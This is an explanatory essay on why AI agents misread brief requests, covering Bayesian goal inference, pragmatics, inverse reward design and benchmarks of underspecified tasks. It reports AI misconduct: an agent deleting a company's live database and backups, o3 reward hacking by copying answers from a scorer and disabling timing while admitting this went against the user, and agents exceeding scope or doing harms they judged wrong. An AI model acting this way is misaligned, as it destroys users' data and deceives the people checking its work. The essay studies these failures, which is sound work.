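# Why an AI system may fail to infer what a person wants from a brief request or from their behaviour

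## What it means to infer what a person wants

To infer what a person wants, an AI system must reason back from what they say and do to the wishes behind it. Economists have tried to link preferences to choices since the 1930s, and computer scientists have worked on a similar problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, since 2000. The problem came up again when people began making requests in ordinary language to AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software, often without anyone checking each step.

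A request is underspecified when several incompatible actions are consistent with its words and context. Suppose a freelance designer with a nearly full drive types "clear out the old project files" to an agent that can change anything on it. The designer may not think of a signed contract in a project's folder as a project file. "Old" could mean untouched for a year, left over from a finished job, or replaced by a later version, and each reading covers different files. "Clear out" could mean deleting the files or moving them to an archive disk. The designer also hasn't mentioned what must be kept, such as the final artwork a client may ask for again, the invoices, and the font in a 2022 folder that a current job still loads.

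Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, sort the gaps in requests to coding agents by what is missing: the intended action, the object it applies to, or whether it affects a contained system or a shared one where a mistake spreads and nobody can undo it. They took the division from a US government standard for deciding who may do what to a computer resource, and they treat these details as the minimum an agent needs to act safely. For example, "the old one" leaves the object unclear when several things match it. In a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, an agent was reportedly working on a staging environment, a copy of a system that developers use for testing. The instruction did not confine the agent to that copy, and the agent deleted the company's live database along with backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

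### Words, intended goal and preferences

By "what I want", the designer could mean the words of the request, the intended goal, or their preferences. The intended goal is the outcome the designer wants from the task, including conditions they did not state, such as having enough free space to start the next job and keeping every file that might still matter within reach. That goal serves the designer's preferences, which are their rankings of one outcome above another. For example, they would rather pay for a second disk than lose a client.

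An agent can follow the words of a request and miss the goal. For example, it might do exactly what the request says by deleting everything in the projects folder that nobody has opened since January, including contracts. It can also achieve the goal without following the words, by removing 200 gigabytes of a video editor's temporary files and leaving the projects alone. The goal can conflict with the designer's preferences when the designer is wrong about something. Perhaps they want the agent to delete their drafts because they believe a backup exists, but the backup stopped running in March. An agent that deletes the drafts has read the request correctly and achieved the intended goal, but the designer would much rather have a full drive than lose the drafts.

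Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, draws similar distinctions between what an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, or the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed. Gabriel thinks that inferring intentions from instructions may require "a complete model of human language and interaction", and that even this would not be enough, because intentions can themselves be irrational or misinformed.

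Programmers ran into the first of these gaps long before AI agents. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), a command on an old Symbolics Lisp Machine. When a command produced an error, the user could type DWIM, and the machine would try to work out the command they had meant. It succeeded surprisingly often. That user knew from the error that something had gone wrong, but deleting the wrong folder produces no error.

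What a person intends is also narrower than everything they expect to happen. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines intention as "choice with commitment", following Cohen and Levesque (1990), and notes that someone who intends an outcome need not intend all the side effects they foresee. The designer may know that clearing old folders will break links in last year's emails, but breaking them is not part of the goal, so an agent should keep the links working if it can do so without any drawback.

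Preferences are hard to infer from the contents of the drive because they concern outcomes rather than files. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), whether someone prefers a batch of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether they want warmth or a shelter. Similarly, a folder of sketches matters little to the designer unless a client may come back. People also need not have a ranking for every pair of outcomes. According to the same entry, a person with a clear favourite among five objects has no need to rank the other four. Gabriel, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman, similarly describes intentions as typically partial plans that people fill in later. If the designer has never thought about the invoices, there is no settled decision about them for the agent to discover.

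Some papers also examine what preferences are based on. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes preferences as dependent on a person's current understanding of the options, and goals as strategies for pursuing values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons. If so, a preference would be useful evidence about those things but a poor final target for an AI system.

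### One formula for words and behaviour

Words and behaviour look like very different evidence, but Bayes' rule handles both:

P(goal | evidence) ∝ P(goal) × P(evidence | goal)

The left side is the probability that the person has a certain goal, given what they said or did. It is proportional (∝) to the prior multiplied by the likelihood. The prior is the probability of that goal before considering that evidence. The likelihood is the probability that a person with that goal would say or do this. Dividing each goal's product by the sum of the products for all goals gives that goal's probability.

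In an example with invented numbers, the designer has only two possible goals, deleting the old files for good or archiving them. Among people in the designer's position, 60 per cent want deletion and 40 per cent want an archive. Those who want deletion say "clear out" 30 per cent of the time, while those who want an archive say it 10 per cent of the time, since they more often say "archive" or "move". Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for deletion and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for archiving. Deletion's share of the total is 0.18 / 0.22, so the request raises the probability of deletion from 60 to 82 per cent.

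The agent then finds that last week the designer moved two finished projects to an archive disk by hand. If 10 per cent of people who want deletion would do that, and 80 per cent of people who want an archive, the products become 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.018 and 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.032. Archiving is now the better guess, at 64 per cent. (Multiplying in this way assumes that, for a given goal, the words and the behaviour do not depend on each other.)

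The likelihood is a model of how the person acts on each goal, and changing it can change the conclusion. If this designer always keeps finished jobs on the archive disk for a month before deleting them, the move is equally probable under both goals. It then doesn't help distinguish them, and the probability that the designer wants deletion returns to 82 per cent on the same evidence. The prior can also mislead. If the designer is tidying the drive before selling the computer, and the agent's list of goals does not include that one, its prior is zero and no evidence can raise it. Most difficulties in inferring what people want arise in the likelihood or the prior.

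Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how much behaviour the formula can cover. They treat each thing a person does as a choice from a set of options, and they assume that people choose better options more often. When someone switches a robot off instead of letting it carry on, the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do was bad. Even the state of a room is evidence. If shoes are lined up at the entrance, somebody took the trouble to arrange them. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this approach, which is that nobody observes the set of options directly. If the designer never knew that the drive could compress old folders, an AI system can learn nothing about what they want from their failure to compress any.

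A person's words and actions are most useful as evidence when combined. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant for a simulated grid of locked doors, where a person might ask "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are several red keys. For each possible goal, the assistant multiplies the prior probability of that goal by the probability that someone pursuing it would have moved as this person did, and by the probability that they would have used these words. A language model supplies the last of these probabilities. The assistant then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals, so it fetches the red key that suits the person's likely goal, whereas an assistant using the words alone might bring any of them. In a simulated household, the person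 puts three plates on the table and asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant has to work out from the plates how many to bring.

In both settings the method was more accurate and more helpful than GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model that accepts images, and than methods that used only the words or only the actions. It depends on the assistant not counting its own actions as evidence of what the person wants. If the assistant has stood still so far and treats that as part of the person's plan, it will conclude that the person needs no help. Both settings were small, though, with four gems to reach in one and six to twelve household tasks in the other, so the assistant could consider every possible goal in turn. Listing every possible goal seems very hard for the designer's drive.

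### Choices over time

Research on inferring wants from behaviour usually describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process, a model of choices made one after another. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) sets out the parts of this model, and the drive can serve as a small example.

A state is a description of the situation, here "cluttered", "archived" or "deleted". An action is something the decision-maker can do in that state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state; "Markov" means that they depend only on the present state and action, and not on anything earlier. In this example every action succeeds for certain, though one could add a small chance that the copying fails. The reward function attaches a number to each action in each state. With one step per week, it might look like this:

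| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered | Wait | Cluttered | 0 |
| Cluttered | Archive | Archived | −2 (an evening of copying) |
| Cluttered | Delete | Deleted | 0 |
| Archived | Wait | Archived | 1 (room to work) |
| Deleted | Wait | Deleted | 0.7 (room to work, minus the occasional missing file) |

The last part is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every week of delay. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. "Archive when cluttered, otherwise wait" is a policy, and its value is the discounted sum of the rewards it brings.

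With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 in every week after the first adds up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Archiving is therefore worth −2 + 9 = 7 and deleting is worth 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, so the best policy is to archive. With a discount factor of 0.8, the same sum is 4. Archiving is then worth 2 and deleting is worth 2.8, so the best policy is to delete, although the reward function has not changed. Someone who watches the designer press delete cannot tell from that alone whether the designer cares little about missing files or about later weeks.

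Reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and searches for a good policy. In chess, the reward is easy to write down as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but nobody has written down a reward for clearing out a drive. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, and that function then takes the place of the goal in Bayes' rule.

### Knowing what someone wants and acting on it

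If the agent deletes the designer's contracts, it may have mistaken them for clutter, or it may have known that the designer would want to keep them and deleted them anyway. Better evidence about the designer helps only with the first failure. "Knowing" here means only that the system gives the right answer when someone asks, or that researchers can find the right answer in its internal activity.

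METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contrasts an AI system that doesn't know what people want with one that can recognise what they want but does something else. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that ran up points by circling endlessly and never finished the race. The agent had no concept of a race and could not have known what its designers meant. When OpenAI's model o3 was asked to write a fast program, it wrote one that took the correct answer from the scoring software and disabled a step needed to time the run properly. When METR asked whether this adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference. On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its exploits were what the user wanted, so a single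 model can show both failures.

By 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases of agents taking steps clearly against the user's intention. The cases come from METR's more interesting test results and from what companies chose to disclose, so the count doesn't show how often this happens. *SEAM* (2026) reports rates for agents that operate software through its screens, using harmful tasks paired with similar harmless ones. When the models could reason first and were asked for their judgement, they answered that the agent should stop on 90 to 97 per cent of the harmful tasks and 9 to 15 per cent of the harmless ones. When they acted on the same pages, they carried out 18 to 51 per cent of the harms, and in more than four-fifths of those cases they had answered that the agent should stop. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) found a similar gap inside language models. All six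 models it examined represented what the sender of a message was trying to do, but three failed to act on it by default.

The two failures are sometimes hard to tell apart. In *SEAM*, agents answered "stop" on 29 to 45 per cent of harmful tasks when the relevant fact about the person was on the record in front of them, but on only 2 to 14 per cent when they had read it in an email several screens earlier. An agent could read on Monday that the contracts must stay and answer correctly if asked then, but have forgotten this by the time it reaches the folder.

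## Why a short request does not settle the goal

When a designer types "clear out the old project files", the request works only if the recipient already knows a great deal. An assistant who had worked in the studio for three years would leave the contracts alone and would know that the shared client folder isn't the designer's to empty. Writing all this down would take longer than clearing out the files, and the list would still be incomplete because the designer has forgotten about a font in the 2022 folder.

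Listeners fill in much of what a request leaves unsaid, and people notice this when someone refuses to do it. *Loopholes*, a study of intentional misunderstandings, treats them as a familiar part of fables, law and everyday life. A teenager told to "take the bins out" might leave them blocking the drive despite knowing what their parent meant. An AI agent can do the same thing because it doesn't know what the parent meant.

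A request usually leaves out several details, so an agent that can easily fill in any one of them may still get the whole request wrong. Suppose the designer's request has ten unstated conditions, and the agent has a 90 per cent chance of guessing each one correctly, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all ten right is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. With twenty conditions, the chance falls to about 12 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting all ten right, the agent would need to guess each one correctly about 99 per cent of the time.

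The result depends heavily on the assumption that mistakes are independent. An agent that understands how designers work might make all its mistakes on the same jobs, in which case the chance of a perfect result would be 90 per cent. If each kind of mistake fell on a different tenth of the jobs, every job would contain a mistake. The calculation also treats all mistakes alike, although the designer would mind a lost contract far more than a broken link.

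### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the AI-risk nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines a device that adds nothing to the request it is given. The device, called the Outcome Pump, contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the user chooses heads and flips a coin, the coin comes up heads. The user can also set the chance of a reset for each outcome. If that chance is 99 per cent after heads and 1 per cent after tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads.

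The user in the story is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and their elderly mother is trapped inside. The pump doesn't accept English, so the user holds up a photograph for its scanners to match. The user then sets the chance of a reset to fall as their mother gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which quickly increases the distance.

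The pump has a safeguard called the Emergency Regret Button. By default, the pump makes any future in which the user presses the button extremely unlikely, which should rule out anything the user would hate. But a burning beam crushes the user before they can reach the button, and this future satisfies the rule because the button is never pressed.

Suppose a user asks for their mother to be removed from a burning building and forbids explosions. The request could still be met by her falling out of a second-storey window and breaking her neck. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people judge a plan by looking ahead to its consequences, and never consider the plans they would find appalling. Nobody has a ready-made rule against blowing up a building with their mother in it, so nobody thinks to state one. Each prohibition the user adds covers only one such judgement, and the user would need one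 for every way events could unfold. Many of the judgements are also matters of degree. A rescue that leaves the mother badly burned is worse than one that leaves her unhurt, and losing the family dog would be acceptable but still a loss. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

That claim is true of a device that can bring about anything physically possible, but too strong for an agent with only a few possible actions. Yudkowsky does set aside genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". If the designer's agent can only move files to a bin from which the designer can restore them, most of the unstated conditions matter little.

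In a preface added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, meaning the length of their shortest exact description. That length matters because it is the amount of information that would have to get into the goals of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). How well such a system could predict people's wishes is a different question. Many readers took the story as a prediction that AI systems would fail to understand what people want, but Yudkowsky rejects this reading and points out that the pump is not an AI.

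### What language models' grasp of instructions shows

By then the essay was part of a dispute. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should take GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as evidence that aligning AI was easier than they had supposed. Barnett accepted that they had never expected AI to be unable to understand human values, and did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

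Barnett starts from two ways an instruction can fail. It may not capture what the person wants, or the recipient may not want to follow it. Barnett thinks MIRI expected both problems to be hard, and cites a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes. GPT-4, by contrast, generally does what people mean, and if someone asks it whether an outcome is good, it judges about as well as an average person.

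People can ask GPT-4 how good an outcome is and use its answers as a working measure. Barnett thinks this goes beyond understanding, because a system that merely understood might lie or stay silent. If that measure is adequate, the builders of a later system would only have to make the system aim for outcomes that score well on it, and nobody would have to write out the long description that the user of the Outcome Pump lacked.

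Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that this confuses what a system believes with what it prefers. Predicting what people would say about the burning building takes only beliefs, and he would have agreed in 2007 that a superintelligence could do it. Correct answers from a language model show that the information has reached its beliefs. To produce outcomes that people want, the same information has to be in the part of the system that steers its actions. As an illustration, Yudkowsky puts the amount at 13,333 bits, or answers to yes-or-no questions, and adds that anything between a hundred bits and a billion would pose much the same problem. He does not claim that getting the information into that part of the system is difficult, only that someone has to do it.

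One response to this was that language models carry out the instructions they understand, so their behaviour is evidence about more than their beliefs. It also raised the question of how capable a system would have to be before the misreadings began. For example, would it count against the theory if a model outperformed 99 per cent of people on long computer tasks, still did what its users meant, and let them shut it down? The question is fair because a theory that applies only to systems nobody has built can't be tested on the ones that exist.

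I expect most users would agree with Barnett about everyday requests, because language models seldom take an instruction as literally as the broom did.

But Yudkowsky's distinction also applies to systems far short of superintelligence. OpenAI's o3 told METR that the exploit it had used went against the user's intention, so it had the right belief about what the user wanted but acted against it. How much this matters depends partly on what people want the system for. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues for aiming at systems that follow instructions safely, which leaves much more room for error than building a system whose long-term goals people would be happy to see pursued to the extreme.

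The designer's case raises a further problem, separate from this dispute. A model can learn from what millions of people have written that nearly everyone wants their mother to come out alive. But it can know human values well and still have to guess how long this designer keeps drafts, because that is a fact about one person.

### Asking why the speaker chose these words

A listener can learn more from a request by considering what the speaker could have said instead. Linguists call this pragmatic inference, and the usual account of it goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who says "I ate some of the cookies." This would be literally true even if she had eaten them all, but then "all" would have been more precise, so her listener Bob concludes that some are left.

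The Rational Speech Act framework, which *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes as recursive reasoning between speakers and listeners, turns this into a calculation. It starts with an imaginary literal listener, who considers only which situations the words fit. "Some" fits both possibilities, so this listener gives each a probability of 1/2. "All" fits only one, which gets a probability of 1. The speaker then chooses words according to how well they would inform that listener:

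P(words | meaning) ∝ (literal listener's probability of that meaning)^β

The number β measures how consistently the speaker picks the more informative phrase. If Alice ate every cookie and β is 1, "all" has a weight of 1 and "some" a weight of 1/2, so she says "some" a third of the time. If she left a few, she can truthfully say only "some". The pragmatic listener who hears "some" then applies Bayes' rule. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that some cookies are left is 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75 per cent. When β is 4, it rises to 94 per cent.

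The same reasoning applies to the word "old" in the designer's request. Suppose it could mean files from finished jobs, files that nobody has opened for a year, or everything in either group. A designer who means just one group could name it, for example by saying "the finished jobs", and does so half the time. A designer who means both has no better short phrase, and says "old project files" 90 per cent of the time. With invented priors, the calculation goes like this:

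| Meaning of "old" | Prior | Probability of these words | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished jobs | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Unopened for a year | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Either group | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The posterior, or the probability after hearing the request, is each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.54. (The posteriors add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding.) A literal listener would have learned nothing, since the phrase fits all three meanings. The pragmatic listener raises the probability of the broadest meaning from 10 to 17 per cent because the designer used a vague word. "Finished jobs" is still the best guess, but an agent that acts on it has a 44 per cent chance of being wrong. The agent could start with files from finished jobs, if nobody has opened them for a year, since those files are old under all three meanings.

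Now suppose the agent knows that the drive is full and that a large video project arrives tonight. It might then start with priors of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The products become 0.15, 0.10 and 0.45, and the posteriors become 0.21, 0.14 and 0.64. The broadest meaning is now the best guess, although the designer typed the same words and the agent has the same model of how designers talk. Two agents that understand English equally well can therefore interpret the same request differently because only one has checked the free space.

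People seem to adapt their words to what the listener will need. Sumers and colleagues asked participants to guide tourists who were picking mushrooms. A participant could either tell the tourist which mushroom to pick, such as the spotted red one, or describe how good or bad a feature was, such as the colour blue. The 99 participants included in the analysis produced 2,772 messages. They favoured instructions when a tourist would visit only the patch in view, and descriptions when the tourist would go on to patches the participant couldn't see. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) had found the same pattern in simulations.

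The best pragmatic listener, which inferred both what the speaker valued and how far ahead the speaker was thinking, earned an average reward of 0.94 on future patches, against 0.79 for the literal listener. For the designer's agent, "delete the 2019 folder" is probably about today, while "I never reopen a job once the client has paid" will still be useful next month. However, the participants chose their messages from menus of nine instructions and sixteen descriptions, and people typing freely can phrase a wish in far more ways.

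Pragmatic inference can also lead a system to read too much into what someone does. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches a person to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a person who is just getting somewhere is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a person who is trying to teach the robot always takes the grass. The robot sees the person take the pavement. If it starts out considering both possibilities equally likely and assumes the person isn't teaching, it puts the probability that grass is forbidden at two-thirds. If it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, which is unjustified if the person was only walking to work.

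Milli and Dragan proved that this second mistake is always at least as bad as the first. A literal robot paired with a person who teaches does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching paired with a person who doesn't. This follows because, by definition, a teaching person does at least as well with the literal robot as an ordinary person does, and the literal robot is the best possible partner for the ordinary person. In data from 60 people moving through a grid of safe and dangerous tiles, the literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant.

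These results concern movements, but a hurried request carries the same risk. If the designer says "old project files" out of habit, regardless of what they mean, the agent's posteriors equal its priors, and it should infer nothing from the fact that the designer didn't say "finished jobs".

### Treating a stated objective as evidence

Before people could give AI systems requests in ordinary language, they often had to write what they wanted as a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied the pragmatic idea to these functions, proposing that a robot should treat the written function as evidence about the true one and interpret it in the setting its author had in mind.

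"Inverse Reward Design" describes an engineer called Alice who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects it to meet grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function for those. If the robot then meets lava, which Alice never considered, and takes her reward function literally, it may drive straight in.

The method begins with a model of how Alice chose what to write:

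P(stated reward | true reward, setting) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the value, measured by the true reward, of the behaviour that the stated reward would produce in the setting Alice imagined. The exponential makes rewards that lead to better behaviour more probable, and β measures how good Alice is at writing them. Bayes' rule then reverses the direction:

P(true reward | stated reward, setting) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward, setting) × P(true reward)

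Alice's setting contained no lava, so a true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it give the same V. The reward function she wrote is equally probable under both. The robot learns from it that she dislikes grass, but its beliefs about lava do not change.

A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava may still enter it. Suppose it thinks lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward will treat lava as harmless and take a short cut through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst of a sample of plausible reward functions. In simulated grids, these robots entered lava less often than robots that followed the stated reward literally. The task was much harder when software had first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the software could label lava as a target.

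The calculation is difficult even in a small grid. To work out how probable Alice's choice of reward function was, the robot has to compare it with every other reward function she could have written, including the behaviour each would have produced. One shortcut is to treat her reward function as a set of demonstrations of good behaviour in her setting, and then apply inverse reinforcement learning. The more skilled the robot assumes Alice to be, the more demonstrations it includes in the set.

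What the system infers depends on what it assumes about the person who wrote the reward or request. If the robot wrongly believes that Alice tested her reward on maps with lava, it will treat the missing penalty as evidence that she doesn't mind lava. The designer's agent could make the same mistake by assuming that the designer looked through every folder before typing the request. It would then take the designer's silence about the contracts as permission to delete them.

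Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged other limits. Their simple model of Alice's mistakes left out systematic errors, and their reward functions only added up weighted features. Planning for the worst also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The researchers expected that asking the reward function's author follow-up questions would be key.

Later work kept the idea but changed how people supply the evidence. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) let designers write a separate reward for each environment, which reduced their burden and improved performance overall. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) still assumed that a designer knows the true reward only implicitly but can choose a stated reward that works in training. Sumers and colleagues then extended the approach to language by treating what people say as a stated reward.

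By 2026, researchers were having language models write the reward functions. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) prompts a model to act as a reward engineer and add rewards that reflect a user's stated preference. *RDA* (2026) defines the task as finding the reward function whose resulting policy scores highest when a human or automated scorer compares its behaviour with the instruction. Alice no longer has to choose numbers, but her instruction becomes the standard for success, whereas inverse reward design would have treated it as evidence of what she wants. If she forgets to mention lava, a robot that drives through it can still get a perfect score, unless the scorer infers what she left out.

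## How AI agents fill in what a request leaves out

Researchers study how an AI system fills the gaps in a request by taking a detailed request and removing some of the details without changing the task. In the designer's case, they would give one agent a full page about which files to keep and another only "clear out the old project files", then compare the two drives.

### What language models do by default

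Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, ran this kind of test on the prompts that software developers write for their products. These prompts have to work on inputs the developer will never see, whereas someone chatting with a language model can try again after a bad answer. The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions). For example, a travel adviser should warn people about the weather. Some requirements came from published prompts and others from GPT-4o's suggestions, and at least one of three human annotators had to consider each requirement important. In the main test, every prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements, and the researchers checked the answers against all 20.

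The models are old by now: GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and o3-mini from January 2025. In 41.1 per cent of cases, they satisfied an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. They did best on format requirements, reaching that level in 70.7 per cent of cases, because they often put a summary at the top or avoided special characters anyway. On conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations, they reached it in 22.9 per cent. Yang and colleagues think that developers train language models to meet the requirements that suit nearly everyone. Such a default works like a prior, and it helps least when a person's situation is unusual. The designer's agent may well give the archive folders tidy names without being told to, but it is less likely to guess that contracts must stay until the client has paid.

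Defaults also change when a company updates its model. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that performance on 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements fell by more than 20 per cent, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between May and August 2024, GPT-4o became 48 per cent less likely to produce skimmable answers. A developer who liked those answers but never wrote that down would have had no reason to test for them.

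Stating every requirement in the prompt also lowered performance. When a prompt contained only one requirement, the models met it 98.7 per cent of the time. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0 per cent for GPT-4o, or about 16 of the 19, and to 79.7 per cent for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, such as when a product description had to be easy to skim but also follow other formatting rules. The models also missed requirements that had no obvious conflict with the others. GPT-4o's accuracy on "use analogies and examples" fell by 81.3 per cent as the list grew. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

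Llama 3.3 performed better when software searched for the requirements worth stating and dropped the rest. Accuracy rose by 3.8 per cent, and the prompts became more than 40 per cent shorter. Developers seem to be bad at choosing which requirements to state, since the models already met 65.2 per cent of the requirements taken from real prompts without seeing them. Newer models can probably follow longer lists, so the measured drops in accuracy with long lists may be out of date, but even a more capable model can't satisfy two requirements that contradict each other.

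### Agents that act on a guess

An agent that guesses wrongly what a request leaves out may delete something, rather than just give a worse answer. Ji and colleagues built a test called UnderSpecBench to measure this in DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. It has 69 families of tasks, such as deleting out-of-date branches of code or undoing a release. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool.

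For each family, the researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction by hand and produced 31 others by substituting vaguer or riskier phrases. They varied the three details they consider essential for acting safely: the action (four levels of clarity), its target (four levels) and the possible damage (two levels). This produced 32 versions of each task, all with the same correct action, and 2,208 prompts in total. The agents worked in sealed copies of a computer system with confirmation steps switched off, and a program compared the system before and after each run.

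Ji and colleagues tested five pairings of a model with a harness, the software that runs the model's commands and returns the results. Two of the three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, are small ones from late 2025, and DeepSeek-v4 is from 2026. An agent crossed a boundary if it changed the wrong object or did more than the task needed. This happened in 27.0 to 46.3 per cent of all runs, and in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which the agent acted. The abstract gives the higher range as a share of all runs, but the introduction gives it as a share of runs in which the agent acted, and the detailed results fit the introduction. DeepSeek-v4, for example, acted in 83.0 per cent of its runs and crossed a boundary in 46.3 per cent of its runs, which is 55.8 per cent of those in which it acted.

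Agents did worst when the request was vague about which object to act on. When the instruction named a single object in full, 67.9 per cent of the runs in which agents acted were safe successes, in which the agent did the intended thing and nothing else. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6 per cent, and agents acted on a wrong object 75.1 per cent of the time. Reading the request better would not have helped much. If four objects fit a phrase equally well, an agent that picks one will be wrong three times out of four, so its mistake is choosing without more information. Vague wording about the action mattered less, lowering safe successes from 50.9 to 29.4 per cent, since an agent that knows the exact object can often work out what to do with it.

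The possible damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0 per cent when it described a shared one. How often they stopped to ask depended mainly on the model. A careful person who was unsure which database to delete would surely hesitate more if one of them was live. The possible damage had only two levels and was conveyed only by the wording, so the difference may have been too faint to affect the agents, but the result was similar for all five pairings.

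Vague instructions can't explain every violation, because agents that acted did more than necessary in 31.4 per cent of runs even when the request fully named the target. Agents exceeded the scope in 77.2 per cent of runs on infrastructure and monitoring and 59.8 per cent on deployment and traffic, compared with 14.4 to 37.6 per cent on other kinds of task. Those two kinds of task involve shared settings, where one edit can affect far more than the object in the request. On the designer's computer, for example, changing the backup schedule affects every folder, while deleting a sketch affects one file.

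### Missing goals, context and limits

Deleting different parts of a request causes different failures. For *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 computer tasks from two existing benchmarks and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete, and the other six made the goal, the context or the limits either ambiguous or missing. The goal is the result the user wants, the context includes facts such as which data source to trust, and the limits are rules about what the agent may access or change. They ran every version three times with each pairing of five models and four harnesses, for 20,160 runs. The models were two versions of DeepSeek-v4, two versions of GPT-5.6, and GLM-5.3, all from 2026.

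A run succeeded only if the agent finished the intended task and also kept within the limits of the complete version:

| Version of the request | Finished the task (%) | Kept within the limits (%) | Succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
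| Ambiguous limits | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Missing limits | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Without a clear goal, agents mostly failed to finish. This was partly due to the study's design, because nobody answered the agents' questions and a run that stopped to ask one counted as unfinished. Without clear context, agents used about 60 per cent more text than when the request was complete, perhaps because they were searching through possible sources.

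When the limits were missing, agents finished their tasks as often as before but never succeeded. Huang and colleagues scored them on rules they had not been given, which makes the zero success rate less damning. In one scheduling task, the researchers removed the sentence that prohibited access to certain material. An agent that then opened the material broke a rule it could not read, although a cautious agent might have guessed that something was off limits. Missing limits are dangerous because the finished work looks the same whether or not the agent has broken one. If the designer's agent frees up the space by moving client files to a public server, the drive will still look as it should.

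Models that did well on complete requests did not always do well at filling gaps. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates on complete requests but the lowest averages on the other six versions. Success also varied between attempts at the same task. The lighter DeepSeek model succeeded at least once in three attempts on 39.9 per cent of the incomplete tasks, but succeeded all three times on only 11.0 per cent. An agent that interprets a short request correctly once therefore cannot be relied on to do so again.

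### Well-sourced answers to the wrong question

A wrong guess can be similarly hard to spot in a research report. A deep research agent searches the web over many steps and writes a long answer with citations, and the reader may not notice that it answers a slightly different question from the one they asked.

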